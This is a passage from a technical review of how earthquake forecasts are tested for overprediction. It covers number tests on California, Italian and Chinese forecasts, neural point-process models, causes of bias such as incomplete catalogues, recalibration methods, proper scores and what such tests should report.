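One sequence was also not enough to distinguish the versions with and without faults. Savran and colleagues expect the two to differ substantially in only about one in 20 sequences, when a large aftershock ruptures a mapped fault. They recommended testing the model on all well-recorded aftershock sequences in California. Savran, Milner and colleagues then computed forecasts for every week from 1986 through 2019, nearly 1,800 in all, and examined how variation in aftershock productivity affects the results (*Retrospective Evaluation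 of Weekly UCERF3-ETAS forecasts of California Seismicity*, 2021).

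## What long-running tests in California and elsewhere found

Records that run for years include many aftershock sequences and the quiet periods between them, so they can show whether a model predicts too many earthquakes on average. In California, nearly all the long-term forecasts that modellers had fixed by 2010 were too high for the years that followed. These failures are weaker evidence of a common flaw than their number suggests, because all the models were tested against the same low counts.

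### The RELM forecasts in different periods

The RELM modellers fixed their five-year forecasts before 2006. In *Prospective and retrospective evaluation of five-year earthquake forecast models for California*, Strader, Schneider and Schorlemmer (2017) tested 12 of these forecasts on mainshocks of magnitude 4.95 or more, first for 2006–2010 and then, without changing them, for 2011–2015. Four forecast too many earthquakes in the first period, and 11 did in the second. Two official US models used for hazard analysis in California, UCERF2 and the National Seismic Hazard Mapping Project model, passed in both periods but forecast too few earthquakes for the 40 years from 1967 to 2006.

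The tests assumed Poisson counts. For each observed count, a Poisson test accepts a certain range of forecasts, and these ranges explain most of the pattern:

| Period | Mainshocks in California | Forecasts that pass, per five years |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2010 | 17 | 9.9 to 27.2 |
| 2011–2015 | 12 | 6.2 to 21.0 |
| 2006–2015 | 29 | 9.7 to 20.8 |
| 1967–2006 | 179 | 19.2 to 25.9 |

The long-run average was 22.4 mainshocks per five years. A forecast of exactly that number would have passed the number test in 2006–2010 and failed it in 2011–2015, with a δ2 of 0.013. The best RELM forecast of the first period, by Helmstetter and colleagues, also passed in 2006–2010. It was too high for 2011–2015 and for the ten years together, but consistent with the 40-year record. The official models passed in the quieter years because their rates were low, below 19.2 if they covered the whole state.

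Strader and colleagues suggest that those rates may have been low because the official modellers had removed aftershocks from their data with a method that usually removes more earthquakes than the one used for the test. The modellers may therefore have been forecasting a narrower class of events.

The change from pass to fail does not show that California's earthquake rate changed. At a constant rate, 29 mainshocks would split between the two periods at least as unevenly as 17 and 12 about 46% of the time. In the southern region that two of the forecasts covered, the count fell from 11 to 4, a split at least that uneven would occur about 12% of the time at a constant rate. Strader and colleagues conclude that five years is too short to judge a long-term forecast.

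The Poisson ranges may also be too narrow. Strader and colleagues cite an average of 10.59 mainshocks per two and a half years between 1932 and 2004, with a standard deviation of 9.99. If both figures describe the same counts, the standard deviation is about three times what a Poisson distribution would give. They kept the Poisson distribution because earlier comparisons had found that using a negative binomial made little difference, but that finding is hard to reconcile with so much variation.

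### Twenty-two forecasts for 2011–2020

Bayona, Savran and colleagues (2022), in *Prospective evaluation of multiplicative hybrid earthquake forecasting models in California*, tested 22 forecasts that included aftershocks. Six were original RELM forecasts and 16 were hybrids, which multiply the Helmstetter forecast by a function of one or more others. California had 40 earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more in the test decade, compared with 53 in the decade before and 83 in the 1990s.

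All 22 forecasts were too high and failed the Poisson number test. Only a few passed a negative binomial test that took its variance from past decades. The statewide variance of 314 is a rough estimate because the record since 1932 contains only about eight decades.

The modellers had scaled the hybrids to match the earthquakes of 2006–2010. The whole state had 31 in those five years, which gives a forecast of 62 per decade. With 40 observed, δ2 is 0.002 under a Poisson distribution but about 0.10 under a negative binomial with variance 314, so whether the forecast passes the number test depends on the distribution used.

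In southern California, the hybrids forecast 44 earthquakes, but only 13 or 16 occurred, depending on the exact region. For the count of 13, δ2 is less than one in ten million under the Poisson distribution and still only 0.002 with the historical variance for that region.

Bayona and colleagues also applied a Bonferroni correction. They ran three kinds of consistency test, but in simulations the two that depend on location were strongly correlated with each other and almost uncorrelated with the number test. So they corrected for two tests, lowering the significance level from 0.05 to 0.025. In southern California, two forecasts passed the negative binomial test at 0.05, two more passed at 0.025, and the other nine failed at both levels.

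This correction accounts for the number of tests applied to each model, but not for the number of models. Dividing 0.05 by 22 would leave about 0.0011 for each tail. A statewide forecast of 62 would then pass even the Poisson test, but the southern hybrids would still fail it.

These researchers' p-value formula leaves the observed count out of the upper tail, as the old single score did. This flaw made no difference here because every failure was in the lower tail.

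### One count shared by many models

With 40 observed earthquakes, a Poisson test rejects every forecast above 54.5 as too high. All nine statewide forecasts failed because nine modelling teams or combinations produced totals above 54.5. Since the test compared each total with the same count of 40, the nine failures are not separate observations of California's earthquakes.

The hybrids overlap even more. The five statewide hybrids have nearly the same forecast total because their makers scaled them all to the same 31 earthquakes, so their number tests are in effect one test repeated five times.

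Suppose 20 modellers all forecast 62 earthquakes a decade, and 62 is the long-run average. If decade counts vary as much as the historical variance implies, the count will be 46 or lower in about one decade in five, and all 20 Poisson forecasts will then fail as too high. If each forecast were instead tested on a different, independent decade, all 20 would fail about once in 10¹⁴ attempts.

A Bonferroni correction limits the chance of a false rejection, but 20 rejections based on one count are still not 20 independent findings.

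Testing every model against the same earthquake count is less of a problem when testers compare the models with each other, because a quiet decade affects all of them. If one model forecast 44 earthquakes in a region and another forecast 25, a count of 13 favours the second, whatever caused the low count. But a quiet decade also favours low forecasts in general, as the official models' results show.

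### Next-day forecasts in California

A much larger experiment tested next-day forecasts that CSEP's computers issued automatically. *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with decadal prospective observations in California* evaluates 27 models and more than 50,000 forecasts from August 2007 to August 2018 against 597 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more. About a quarter of the models were consistent with the number of earthquakes, two-thirds with their locations and 95% with their magnitudes.

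Such earthquakes occurred only about once a week, too rarely for a daily number test to detect overprediction. Testers have to add up the counts over many days, which makes the test strict. With 597 earthquakes, a Poisson test rejects any forecast total that is more than about 8% too high or too low.

A model can therefore fail a formal test with a fairly small error. *How Good are Next-Day Earthquake Forecasts?* (Bayona, Werner and colleagues, 2024) described the total counts from most models as "nearly consistent" with the observations, which is compatible with three-quarters of them failing.

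The tests were also stricter for some models than for others, because newer models joined late and processing failures destroyed some forecasts. *A Decade of Prospective Evaluations of One-Day Seismicity Forecasts for California* (Bayona, Herrmann and colleagues, 2023) presented early results for 11 models and counted only the earthquakes on days for which a model's forecast existed. The count ranged from 38 to 579, depending on the model. A forecast can be 37% too high and still pass a Poisson test with 38 earthquakes, but only 8% too high with 579.

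For earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more, Bayona and colleagues show both Poisson and negative binomial intervals in the 2026 supplement. They shade the models by the size of the error, from less than 60% to more than 100%. Forecasts with errors this large can still pass the test because so few of these earthquakes occurred. There were seven between January 2013 and July 2016, and a Poisson test with seven observed earthquakes accepts any forecast from 2.8 to 14.4.

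In the early results, most of the 11 models forecast too many earthquakes in quiet times and too few during sequences. Bayona and colleagues suggested that the parameters controlling how many earthquakes a model produces may need regular updating.

Part of this contrast may come from sorting the periods by their outcome. A fairer comparison would define active days in advance, for example as all days within a month of an earthquake of magnitude 6 or more. The two errors also partly cancel in the total.

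### UCERF3-ETAS day by day

UCERF3-ETAS forecast too many earthquakes for most weeks of the Ridgecrest sequence, but it did better in a test of daily forecasts. In *Evaluation of 10 Years of UCERF3-ETAS Next-day Forecasts*, Serafini, Werner and colleagues (2025) generated 100,000 simulated catalogues for every day from August 2008 to August 2018 and compared them with 15,227 earthquakes of magnitude 2.5 or more. The daily counts were mostly consistent with the forecasts, except during a 2014 swarm (a burst of earthquakes without a clear mainshock) near Sheldon in northwestern Nevada.

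Serafini, Bayona and colleagues (2026) reached similar conclusions in an updated evaluation, *A decade-long pseudo-prospective evaluation of UCERF3-ETAS next-day seismicity forecasts*. Using 17,655 earthquakes, they found the forecast counts generally consistent with the observed counts, especially during sequences such as the one after the magnitude 7.2 El Mayor–Cucapah earthquake of 2010. Swarms were again harder to forecast. In most periods UCERF3-ETAS also made better forecasts than the 27 CSEP models, although only the CSEP models had run in real time.

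These results are consistent with the overprediction at Ridgecrest. The average was about four earthquakes a day, but active sequences raised it, so most days had fewer. Even with a Poisson forecast of four, the test rejects the forecast as too high only if no earthquakes occur, which happens on 5% of days if the true mean is three. ETAS distributions are wider than the Poisson, so overprediction is even harder to detect. A forecast could be a third too high every day for ten years and pass nearly all its daily tests. A test of the sum of PIT values over the ten years would show whether this happened.

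### Italy

*Prospective CSEP evaluation of 1-day, 3-month, and 5-year earthquake forecasts* (Taroni, Marzocchi and colleagues, 2018) used five years of Italian data, from 2009 to 2014, with 97 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more. The one-day forecasts were consistent with the total number of earthquakes. None of the three-month models, which do not react to recent earthquakes, produced consistent forecasts.

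The researchers rejected forecasts only at the 1% level because they considered the Poisson test too severe for clustered earthquakes. With 97 observed earthquakes, a Poisson test at that level accepts any forecast total from about 74 to 125. The one-day models could therefore have forecast over a quarter too many earthquakes and still passed.

Italy's official weekly forecasts were too low, unlike California's long-term forecasts, which were too high. *Operational Earthquake Forecasting in Italy* (Spassiani, Falcone and colleagues, 2023) tested 3,407 forecasts issued between January 2013 and May 2020, at least one a day. To reduce the effect of clustering, the study counted the combinations of grid cell and week with at least one earthquake of magnitude 4 or more. There were 151, which was in the upper tail of the simulated totals.

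They attribute this mainly to the hours after the largest shocks, when the catalogue is missing many small earthquakes and the models therefore forecast too few aftershocks. Leaving out one day after each of the six largest shocks greatly reduced the discrepancy.

The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks, however. Spassiani and colleagues simulated each weekly window independently, then divided the totals by 8.8 to correct for the overlap between windows. This gives the right mean but too little spread, because independent errors average out, while counts in real overlapping windows vary together because they include the same earthquakes. The simulated distribution is too narrow by a factor of about three (√8.8).

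### China

In the Chinese experiment, Li and colleagues compared two ETAS models. They did not report number tests, but they did report how often the observed count was higher than in any of the 100,000 simulations. For earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more in the whole region, this happened in 1.2% of 288 months, or three or four months. If the forecasts were correct, the expected number of such months would be less than 0.003.

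These extreme underpredictions include the one for May 2008, when the magnitude 8.0 Wenchuan earthquake occurred. Li and colleagues tried to estimate the probability of that month's count by extending the tail of the simulated distribution. Their estimates for magnitude 3 and above ranged from about 10⁻¹² to 10⁻²³, depending on the model and how much of the tail they used.

Some of their other percentages must mean something other than what they state. For magnitude 5 and cells of 779 square kilometres, they give 50% of all cells and months. The region has about 1,000 such cells, so this would require more than 140,000 earthquakes of magnitude 5 in 24 years.

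A few extreme months do not show whether the forecasts were too high or too low in the rest. The simulated catalogues are public, so anyone could calculate δ1 and δ2 for all 288 months.

### Neural networks

Neural point processes replace the fixed formulas of ETAS with neural networks that learn from the data how past earthquakes affect future ones. Stockman and colleagues compared five of them with ETAS. Only two, called SMASH and DSTPP, could generate simulated catalogues fast enough for daily number tests. The table shows the percentage of days on which each model passed at the 5% level:

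| Catalogue | ETAS | SMASH | DSTPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, magnitude 2.5 and above | 95.8 | 86.2 | 86.7 |
| Southern California | 92.6 | 69.6 | 27.4 |
| San Jacinto fault, magnitude 1.0 and above | 95.4 | 81.7 | 85.7 |
| Salton Sea, magnitude 1.0 and above | 93.6 | 75.8 | 87.7 |
| San Jacinto fault, magnitude 0.6 and above | 88.3 | 69.3 | 0.5 |

ETAS had the highest pass rate on every catalogue. DSTPP systematically forecast too few earthquakes, while SMASH often forecast too many on some days and too few on others. The very low pass rate in the last row comes from a catalogue with about 18 earthquakes a day, enough for a daily test to detect errors that it would miss in the sparser catalogues.

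None of the neural models used the magnitudes of past earthquakes, so they could not forecast more aftershocks for a magnitude 7 earthquake than for a magnitude 3. After the El Mayor–Cucapah earthquake, all three models in the table forecast too few earthquakes at first. The ETAS and SMASH forecasts began to improve after a week, but the DSTPP forecasts did not.

Stockman and colleagues also report a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic for each number test. DSTPP had a lower, apparently better value than ETAS on three of the five catalogues, despite passing less often. The comparison is hard to interpret because, with small daily counts, even a correct forecast does not produce uniform δ2 values.

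### A quiet period or a common error

The Italian, Chinese and neural-network results show that earthquake forecasts are not generally too high, but they do not establish what went wrong in California after 2010. The Californian studies also overlap. The RELM tests for 2011–2015 cover half of the 2011–2020 decade, and the RELM, next-day, UCERF3-ETAS and neural-network evaluations all include the El Mayor–Cucapah sequence.

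Comparing each forecast with a longer record can help separate the explanations. If a forecast is too high for one decade but matches the previous 40 years, a quiet period is the likelier cause. The Helmstetter mainshock forecast is an example. But according to Strader and colleagues, most of the RELM forecasts also exceeded the observed counts over the longer periods. A quiet decade can't explain overprediction for 1967–2006, and the modellers had data on nearly all of those earthquakes when they built their forecasts.

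The southern hybrids had a separate error because they in effect assumed that every five-year period would have as many aftershocks as the one that included El Mayor–Cucapah. Their rate of 44 earthquakes a decade came from 22 in five years, only 11 of which were mainshocks. The quiet years that followed made the error larger, but the forecasts would probably have been too high in an average decade too.

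Waiting for more data in the same region is slow. Suppose the true statewide rate is 40 a decade and the forecast is 62. If decade counts keep their historical standard deviation of about 18, testers would need about four more decades for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Applying the same modelling method in several distant regions would be faster, because a quiet decade in California does not make one in Japan or New Zealand more likely. If its forecasts were too high in most of those regions, the method would probably be the cause.

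Forecasts updated daily provide another check because their models already include data from the recent quiet years, which makes those years a weaker explanation for overprediction. If such a model still forecasts too many earthquakes in total over several years' worth of days that testers had classified in advance as quiet, its background rate or triggering rate is probably wrong.

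## Finding the cause of overprediction and correcting it

Forecasts can be too high because the background or triggering rate is wrong, the record lacks some of the events, the modeller and the tester counted different things, or the modeller fitted the model to an unusually busy period. Each cause needs a different correction. A correct forecast can also look too high in nearly every window, so it is worth ruling that out first.

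### When the mean lies above most of the counts

Suppose a correct forecast gives a 95% chance of a quiet week, with a Poisson count averaging 4, and a 5% chance of an aftershock sequence averaging 164 earthquakes. The mean is 0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 164 = 12, but the median is 4. About 95% of weeks have fewer than 12 earthquakes. If the weeks are independent, a tester who compares each count with the mean has about a 59% chance of finding "overprediction" in every one of ten weeks.

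Adding up the weeks does not remove the problem, because the total is skewed too. It averages 120, but in 60% of ten-week periods no sequence occurs and the total is around 40. A total of 40 has a δ2 of about 0.32 under the correct distribution, but would be practically impossible under a Poisson distribution with mean 120.

Zhong uses the median of the simulated counts as the prediction, because the simulations usually include some outliers. That avoids the false alarm, but the medians for separate periods don't generally sum to the expected total. Ten medians of 4 sum to 40, a third of the expected total, so anyone budgeting for a long period still needs the mean.

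The error measure has to match the type of number forecast. Bosse and colleagues recommend the absolute error for medians and the squared error for means. In the example, stating the median, 4, gives an average absolute error of 9.5, and stating the mean, 12, gives 15.2, so a forecaster judged by absolute error would do best to state a third of the expected number. For forecasts that consist only of an expected count x, Brehmer and colleagues favour the score x − n log x, where n is the observed count. The formula comes from the Poisson likelihood, but its average is lowest when x is the true mean, whatever distribution the counts follow.

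If the midpoints of the PIT values average about 0.5, there is no overprediction to explain, however many counts are below the mean.

### Causes and checks

Werner and colleagues list several reasons why a forecast can fail even if its hypothesis about earthquakes is sound, including software errors, poor data and a modeller's misunderstanding of what to forecast. These are usually easier to check than the hypothesis, so they should come first. The patterns in the table overlap, so the check in the third column is needed to tell the causes apart.

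| Cause | Pattern in the results | Deciding check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small aftershocks missing from the catalogue | Too high for hours or days after a large earthquake, then about right | Repeat the test with a higher magnitude threshold | Raise the threshold, or forecast the number the network can detect |
| Late-reported cases | Too high mainly in the most recent windows | Repeat the test with a later version of the record | Count at a fixed later date, or forecast the provisional count |
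| Different magnitude scale or threshold | Too high by a similar factor everywhere | Recount the fitting period using the test's definition | Convert the magnitudes and refit |
| Busy fitting period | Too high in the test period, about right in the fitting period | Compare the forecast with a longer record | Fit to a longer period |
| Averaged or borrowed parameters | Too high in some regions or sequences, too low in others | Compare observed with expected counts for each one | Let the parameters vary, and update them |
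| Slow response to a turning point | Too low while counts rise, too high while they fall | Split the windows by the trend known when the forecaster issued them | Use a model that reacts faster |

Missing aftershocks can have a large effect. *Aftershock forecasts based on incomplete earthquake catalogues* (Hainzl, Kumazawa and Ogata, 2024) studied the Turkish sequence that began with a magnitude 7.7 earthquake in February 2023. The Turkish catalogue was complete down to magnitude 2 before the mainshock. By an existing rule of thumb, a network misses some magnitude 4 aftershocks in the first two hours after an earthquake of that size, and some or all magnitude 3 aftershocks for two days.

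Their model assumes that for a short blind time T after each earthquake, the network cannot detect smaller ones. If the true rate is R₀, the detectable rate is

R = [1 − exp(−T R₀)] / T.

With T estimated at 162 seconds, the catalogue can record at most about 22 earthquakes an hour. If 100 an hour occur, it records 22, and a correct forecast appears to overpredict by a factor of 4.5. At a true rate of one an hour, it records 98% of earthquakes. Immediately after the mainshock, the estimated true rate was about 500 times the recorded rate.

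Missing earthquakes also distort the model's fit. In an ordinary ETAS model fitted to the incomplete Turkish data, eight magnitude 4.7 aftershocks trigger as many earthquakes as the magnitude 7.7 mainshock. *Bayesian modelling of the temporal evolution of seismicity using the ETAS.inlabru R-package* (2022) describes an experiment with an artificial catalogue of 1,832 earthquakes. Removing the 363 that a network would have missed after a large shock lowered the estimated background rate and biased the triggering parameters too much to ignore in operational forecasting. Missing earthquakes in the fitting data can therefore make forecasts too low, which may partly cancel the apparent overprediction caused by missing earthquakes in the test record.

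Setting the magnitude threshold too low can also hide an error. In the Central Asian data, 55% of the recorded earthquakes above magnitude 3.0 were below 4.5, the magnitude above which the catalogue is complete. When Alim lowered the threshold from 4.5 to 3.0, the Poisson ETAS model underpredicted counts in busy cell-weeks by a factor of 2.8 instead of 8.3.

Reporting delays in epidemics can similarly make a correct forecast look too high. If a forecaster correctly expects 120 cases but a fifth of the reports arrive after the tester's deadline, the provisional count will be about 96. The Poisson δ2 is then 0.014 and the forecast fails. Lopez and colleagues avoided this by judging the COVID-19 forecasts against the cases eventually reported.

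The Italian experiment is a clear case of mismatched magnitude scales. Six forecasts were too high for 1988–1992, when only three earthquakes occurred, and Werner and colleagues found that they were also too high over longer periods. The modellers had calibrated all six on moment magnitudes, although the experiment used local magnitudes, so these failures can't be used to judge the hypotheses behind the models. By the study's conversion formula, a local magnitude of 4.95 corresponds to a moment magnitude of 5.17. Earthquakes typically become about ten times as common for each unit drop in magnitude, so counting from moment magnitude 4.95 instead of 5.17 gives about 64% too many earthquakes.

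Forecasters can easily fit a model to an unusually busy period, because busy periods supply most of the data. Italy had 15, 18, 13, 8 and 23 target earthquakes in five successive decades. A forecaster using only the last decade would have expected nearly three times as many earthquakes as occurred in the decade before. With the historical variance of 64.5, the difference between the counts in two independent decades has a standard deviation of about 11, so a rate taken from one decade will often be far off for another even if the underlying process has not changed. A longer record helps, though perhaps less than its length suggests. *Embracing Data Incompleteness for Better Earthquake Forecasting* (2021) warns that one or two sequences can dominate the estimates of ETAS parameters.

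Borrowed parameters can make forecasts too high or too low. Statewide parameters made them too high at Ridgecrest. *Sequence-Specific Updating of European ETAS Model* reports that a generic European model clearly forecast too few aftershocks for the 2023 Turkish sequence. If the ratio of observed to expected counts varies this much between sequences, lowering every forecast by the same factor will make some of them worse.

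*Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts of epidemics* (Rumack, Tibshirani and Rosenfeld, 2021) describes influenza forecasters who predict too little change from week to week, so their PIT values are usually too high before the seasonal peak and too low after it. A tester with a short series that covered only the weeks after the peak would diagnose systematic overprediction. The American COVID-19 forecasts of January 2021 similarly missed a steep decline, and only the one-week-ahead intervals contained the reported cases.

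### Correcting the level

If the forecasts are too high by a similar factor throughout, the simplest correction is to multiply them by the ratio of observed to expected events. With 90 events observed and 120 expected, the ratio is 0.75, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.60 to 0.92 if the counts are Poisson. If each window has its own uncertain rate, as in the earlier negative binomial example, the interval widens to about 0.5 to 1.0. If all the windows belong to one aftershock sequence, the ratio applies to that sequence and may be wrong for the next.

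A ratio from few events needs pulling back towards 1. Suppose that before the test, the forecaster thought the right multiplier was probably near 1, with a standard deviation of 0.3. With a gamma distribution for the multiplier and Poisson counts, the updated estimate is

(a + observed) / (a + expected), where a = 1/0.3² ≈ 11.1.

For 90 events out of 120, this gives 0.77, close to the raw ratio of 0.75. For a single window with 6 events out of 12, it gives 0.74, compared with a raw ratio of 0.5.

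Deleting each simulated earthquake at random with a probability of 0.25 is better than multiplying every simulated count by 0.75, which would produce fractions and the wrong variance. Random deletion turns a Poisson forecast with mean 12 into one with mean 9, and a negative binomial with mean 12 and variance 36 into one with mean 9 and variance 22.5. For ETAS, changing the parameters and simulating again is more coherent, and the change needed can be small. If each earthquake directly triggers 0.96 others on average, lowering that number to 0.947 reduces the long-run total by a quarter. The reduction is smaller in a short window because later generations of aftershocks fall outside it.

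When the error depends on the size of the forecast, a single ratio is too crude. Brehmer and colleagues use isotonic regression, which assumes only that higher forecasts go with higher average counts. The tester sorts the forecasts from lowest to highest and merges neighbouring groups whenever the observed average falls as the forecast rises. If forecasts of 2, 5, 8, 12 and 20 are followed by counts of 1, 6, 4, 7 and 12, the tester averages the 6 and the 4, and the corrected forecasts are 1, 5, 5, 7 and 12. Five windows are far too few for a reliable correction.

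Rumack and colleagues correct the whole distribution instead. The corrected forecast is F*(n) = G(F(n)), where F is the original cumulative distribution and G(u) is the share of past PIT values at or below u. When the forecast mean is 12 and the true mean is 9, about 52% of PIT values fall in the lowest fifth of the scale, so the correction raises the probability of the corresponding low counts from 20% to about 52%.

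They tested this on 27 influenza forecasters over nine seasons, combining the observed distribution of PIT values with a smooth beta curve and with no correction. To allow for turning points, they used only PIT values from within three weeks of the same point in other seasons. The average score improved for almost all forecasters on predictions one to four weeks ahead, but for only about three-quarters on predictions of the season's onset and peak. The training data for each season included later seasons, which a real-time forecaster would not have had, so the gains may be somewhat optimistic. The method also needs many past forecasts, so with ten windows a simple ratio is about the most the data can support.

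### Updating or rebuilding the model

If new data can show which parameter is wrong, re-estimating it is better than rescaling the forecast, which leaves the cause uncorrected. *Evaluating the Forecasting Performance of U.S. Geological Survey Aftershock Forecasts* describes a prototype that starts with parameters typical of past sequences in the same tectonic region, then updates their distributions as the new sequence develops. The prototype also allows for missing aftershocks, because the data are least complete in the first days. In a pseudo-prospective test on the Turkish sequence, Hainzl and colleagues found that even a small amount of early, incomplete data was enough to predict the daily number of detectable aftershocks well.

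Drawing the parameters from their posterior distribution also widens the forecast, as it should. But it moves the centre only a little, so it cannot correct a large bias.

Sometimes changing the values of the existing parameters is not enough. At the Geysers, a geothermal field in California, operators inject water underground, and the number of earthquakes rises and falls with the amount injected. Shcherbakov (2024), in *A Stochastic Model for Induced Seismicity at the Geothermal Systems*, replaced the constant background rate of ETAS with one that depends on past injection, whose effect fades over about 138 days. Each 120-day forecast used 50,000 simulations with parameters drawn from their posterior distribution. The new model passed every number test, while ETAS with a constant background rate forecast the counts poorly.

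Adding injection to the model did not guarantee a better fit. A version with a background proportional to current injection fitted worse than the version with a constant background. The tests were also retrospective, and a real forecast would need assumptions about future injection.

### Why a wider forecast is not a better one

Widening a forecast's distribution is the easiest way to turn a failure into a pass, but it doesn't correct the mean. One Italian model forecast far too few earthquakes, and the Poisson number test rejected it in four of five decades. When Werner and colleagues used the wider negative binomial distribution, they could not reject it in any decade. Yet the model's five-year mean, scaled to the full five decades, gives about 28 earthquakes, and 77 occurred. A test of the total could still have rejected the model, since even with the wider distribution, the probability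 of 77 or more earthquakes is only about 2% if the decades are independent.

The same thing happens with forecasts that are too high, and the usual safeguard is a proper score. A score is proper if forecasters get the best expected result by stating the distribution they actually believe. One is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which Zhong used for the Amatrice forecasts. Two others, also written so that lower is better, are:

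Logarithmic score = −log P(n)

Interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance of n outside the interval)

Here n is the observed count, and the interval from l to u has a stated probability of 1 − α. For a 95% interval, every event by which the count misses the interval adds 40 to the score.

The table compares four forecasts when the true counts are Poisson with a mean of 9. The scores are long-run averages.

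| Forecast | Windows passing the number test | Logarithmic score | CRPS | Interval score (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson, mean 12 (narrow, too high) | 88% | 2.92 | 2.44 | 21.1 |
| Negative binomial, mean 12, variance 36 (wide, too high) | 99% | 2.81 | 2.29 | 23.3 |
| Negative binomial, mean 9, variance 22.5 (wide, centred) | 99.8% | 2.66 | 1.79 | 18.1 |
| Poisson, mean 9 (correct) | 96% | 2.51 | 1.68 | 13.9 |

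The correct forecast ranks first and the wide, centred forecast second on all three scores, whereas ranking by pass rate would put the correct forecast third. Widening the forecast of 12 improves two of the scores slightly and worsens the other, but moving the centre improves all three. Over ten windows, the wide, centred forecast typically gives the observed counts a joint probability about 13 times as high as the narrow forecast of 12 does.

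The scores can rank forecasts differently when the count is extreme. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, compare two negative binomial forecasts, one with mean 60 and standard deviation 31, the other with mean 80 and standard deviation 27. If 190 cases occur, the first does better on the logarithmic score because its wider distribution gives 190 a slightly higher probability. The second does better on the weighted interval score, which combines several intervals and approximates the CRPS, because it is closer to 190. The second was probably more useful for hospital planning, since a hospital preparing for its pessimistic scenario would have provided 128 beds instead of 118.

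With simulated catalogues, the logarithmic score is infinite if no simulation has the observed count. The FluSight influenza challenge avoided this by capping the penalty at 10, but Bracher and colleagues note that a capped score is no longer proper.

The weighted interval score also splits into a part for width and penalties for overprediction and underprediction. These parts help show why one forecast scored better than another, but they do not diagnose bias. Bosse and colleagues point out that a well-calibrated forecast can have unequal penalties.

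To judge whether a difference in scores could be chance, Brehmer and colleagues use the Diebold–Mariano test, which divides the average difference by its standard error:

z = √T × (average difference) / √(γ₀ + 2γ₁ + … + 2γ_L).

T is the number of windows, γ₀ is the variance of the differences, and γ₁ to γ_L are their covariances one to L windows apart. For weekly forecasts issued daily, L is 6 because each window overlaps the next six.

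Proper scores can still mislead when the test period is unrepresentative. Of the five Italian models in that study, the one with the highest forecasts generally had the worst scores in weeks without earthquakes and often the best in weeks with them. A test period with unusually few earthquakes would have made it look worse than it was.

### Why the likelihood test is lenient

The one-sided likelihood test lets forecasts that are too high pass, as the Italian experiment showed, although it uses nearly the same quantity as the logarithmic score. For Poisson forecasts in small cells with at most one earthquake each, the log-likelihood is

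L = −Λ + Σ log λᵢ,

where Λ is the total forecast and the sum runs over the cells in which earthquakes occurred. Because λᵢ is tiny, every earthquake lowers L considerably.

Suppose a forecaster spreads 12 expected earthquakes evenly over 12,000 cells, so that λᵢ is 0.001 and its logarithm is −6.9. L is about −95 if 12 earthquakes occur and rises to about −47 if only five do. About 99% of the catalogues simulated from the forecast have a likelihood no higher than that of the real record with five earthquakes, so the forecast passes the likelihood test, even though the number test rejects it with a δ2 of 0.020.

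The fault lies in comparing L with the forecast's own simulations. L works properly as a score for comparing forecasts. A forecast of 9 earthquakes, spread evenly, would have had a log-likelihood of −45 for the same five earthquakes, better than the −47 for the forecast of 12. Comparing the record only with simulated catalogues that also contain five earthquakes removes the leniency, but this comparison ignores the total, so the tester still needs a number test.

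### Testing the corrected forecast

Multiplying the forecast of 120 events by 0.75 gives 90, the number that occurred in the same ten windows. The corrected forecast passes the number test on these windows because the forecaster chose the factor to match their total, so testing the correction requires new data.

The new test must allow for the uncertainty of the ratio. For the next ten Poisson windows, the expected total is 90, but the variance to allow for is about 180, half from Poisson scatter and half from having estimated the ratio. A total from about 64 to 116 would be unsurprising. Scoring the original forecast on the new windows is also useful, because if a tester picks the model with the worst record out of 25, part of its error is probably bad luck, and its results will tend to improve without any correction.

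Waiting for new events can take years. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting* (2025) describes delayed prospective testing, in which testers run the model later but give it no data from after the forecast date. For the blind test in Central Asia, Alim recorded predictions in advance and reported the three that did not come true.

### What to report

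A modelling paper may not test its forecasts at all. Lopez and colleagues cite a systematic review in which about a quarter of published COVID-19 models came without any evaluation. They also mention EPIFORGE 2020, a set of guidelines for epidemic forecasting research that recommends one. For a number test, a report should state:

- the region, period, event definition, magnitude scale and threshold, and the version and date of the record
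- when the forecaster fixed the forecast, and which data they had used or seen
- the predictive distribution, the source of its variance, and the number of simulations if there were any
- the observed count, with the forecast mean, median and 95% interval
- δ1 and δ2, the limit for each tail, and the power against an error large enough to matter
- for a series, the results of every window, the ratio of observed to expected events with its uncertainty, and how the test allowed for dependence
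- how many models and statistics the tester tried, and any correction for this
- a proper score, with the score of a simple baseline for comparison
- any change made after seeing the results, and how the changed forecast did on new data

For a single window, most of this fits in a few lines: "The forecast was Poisson with mean 12, median 12 and a 95% interval of 6 to 19, and was fixed before the year began. Five earthquakes of moment magnitude 7 or more occurred. δ1 = 0.992 and δ2 = 0.020, so the forecast fails as too high at 0.025 per tail. The ratio of observed to expected events was 0.42 (95% interval 0.14 to 0.97). The test had 12% power against a forecast a third too high."
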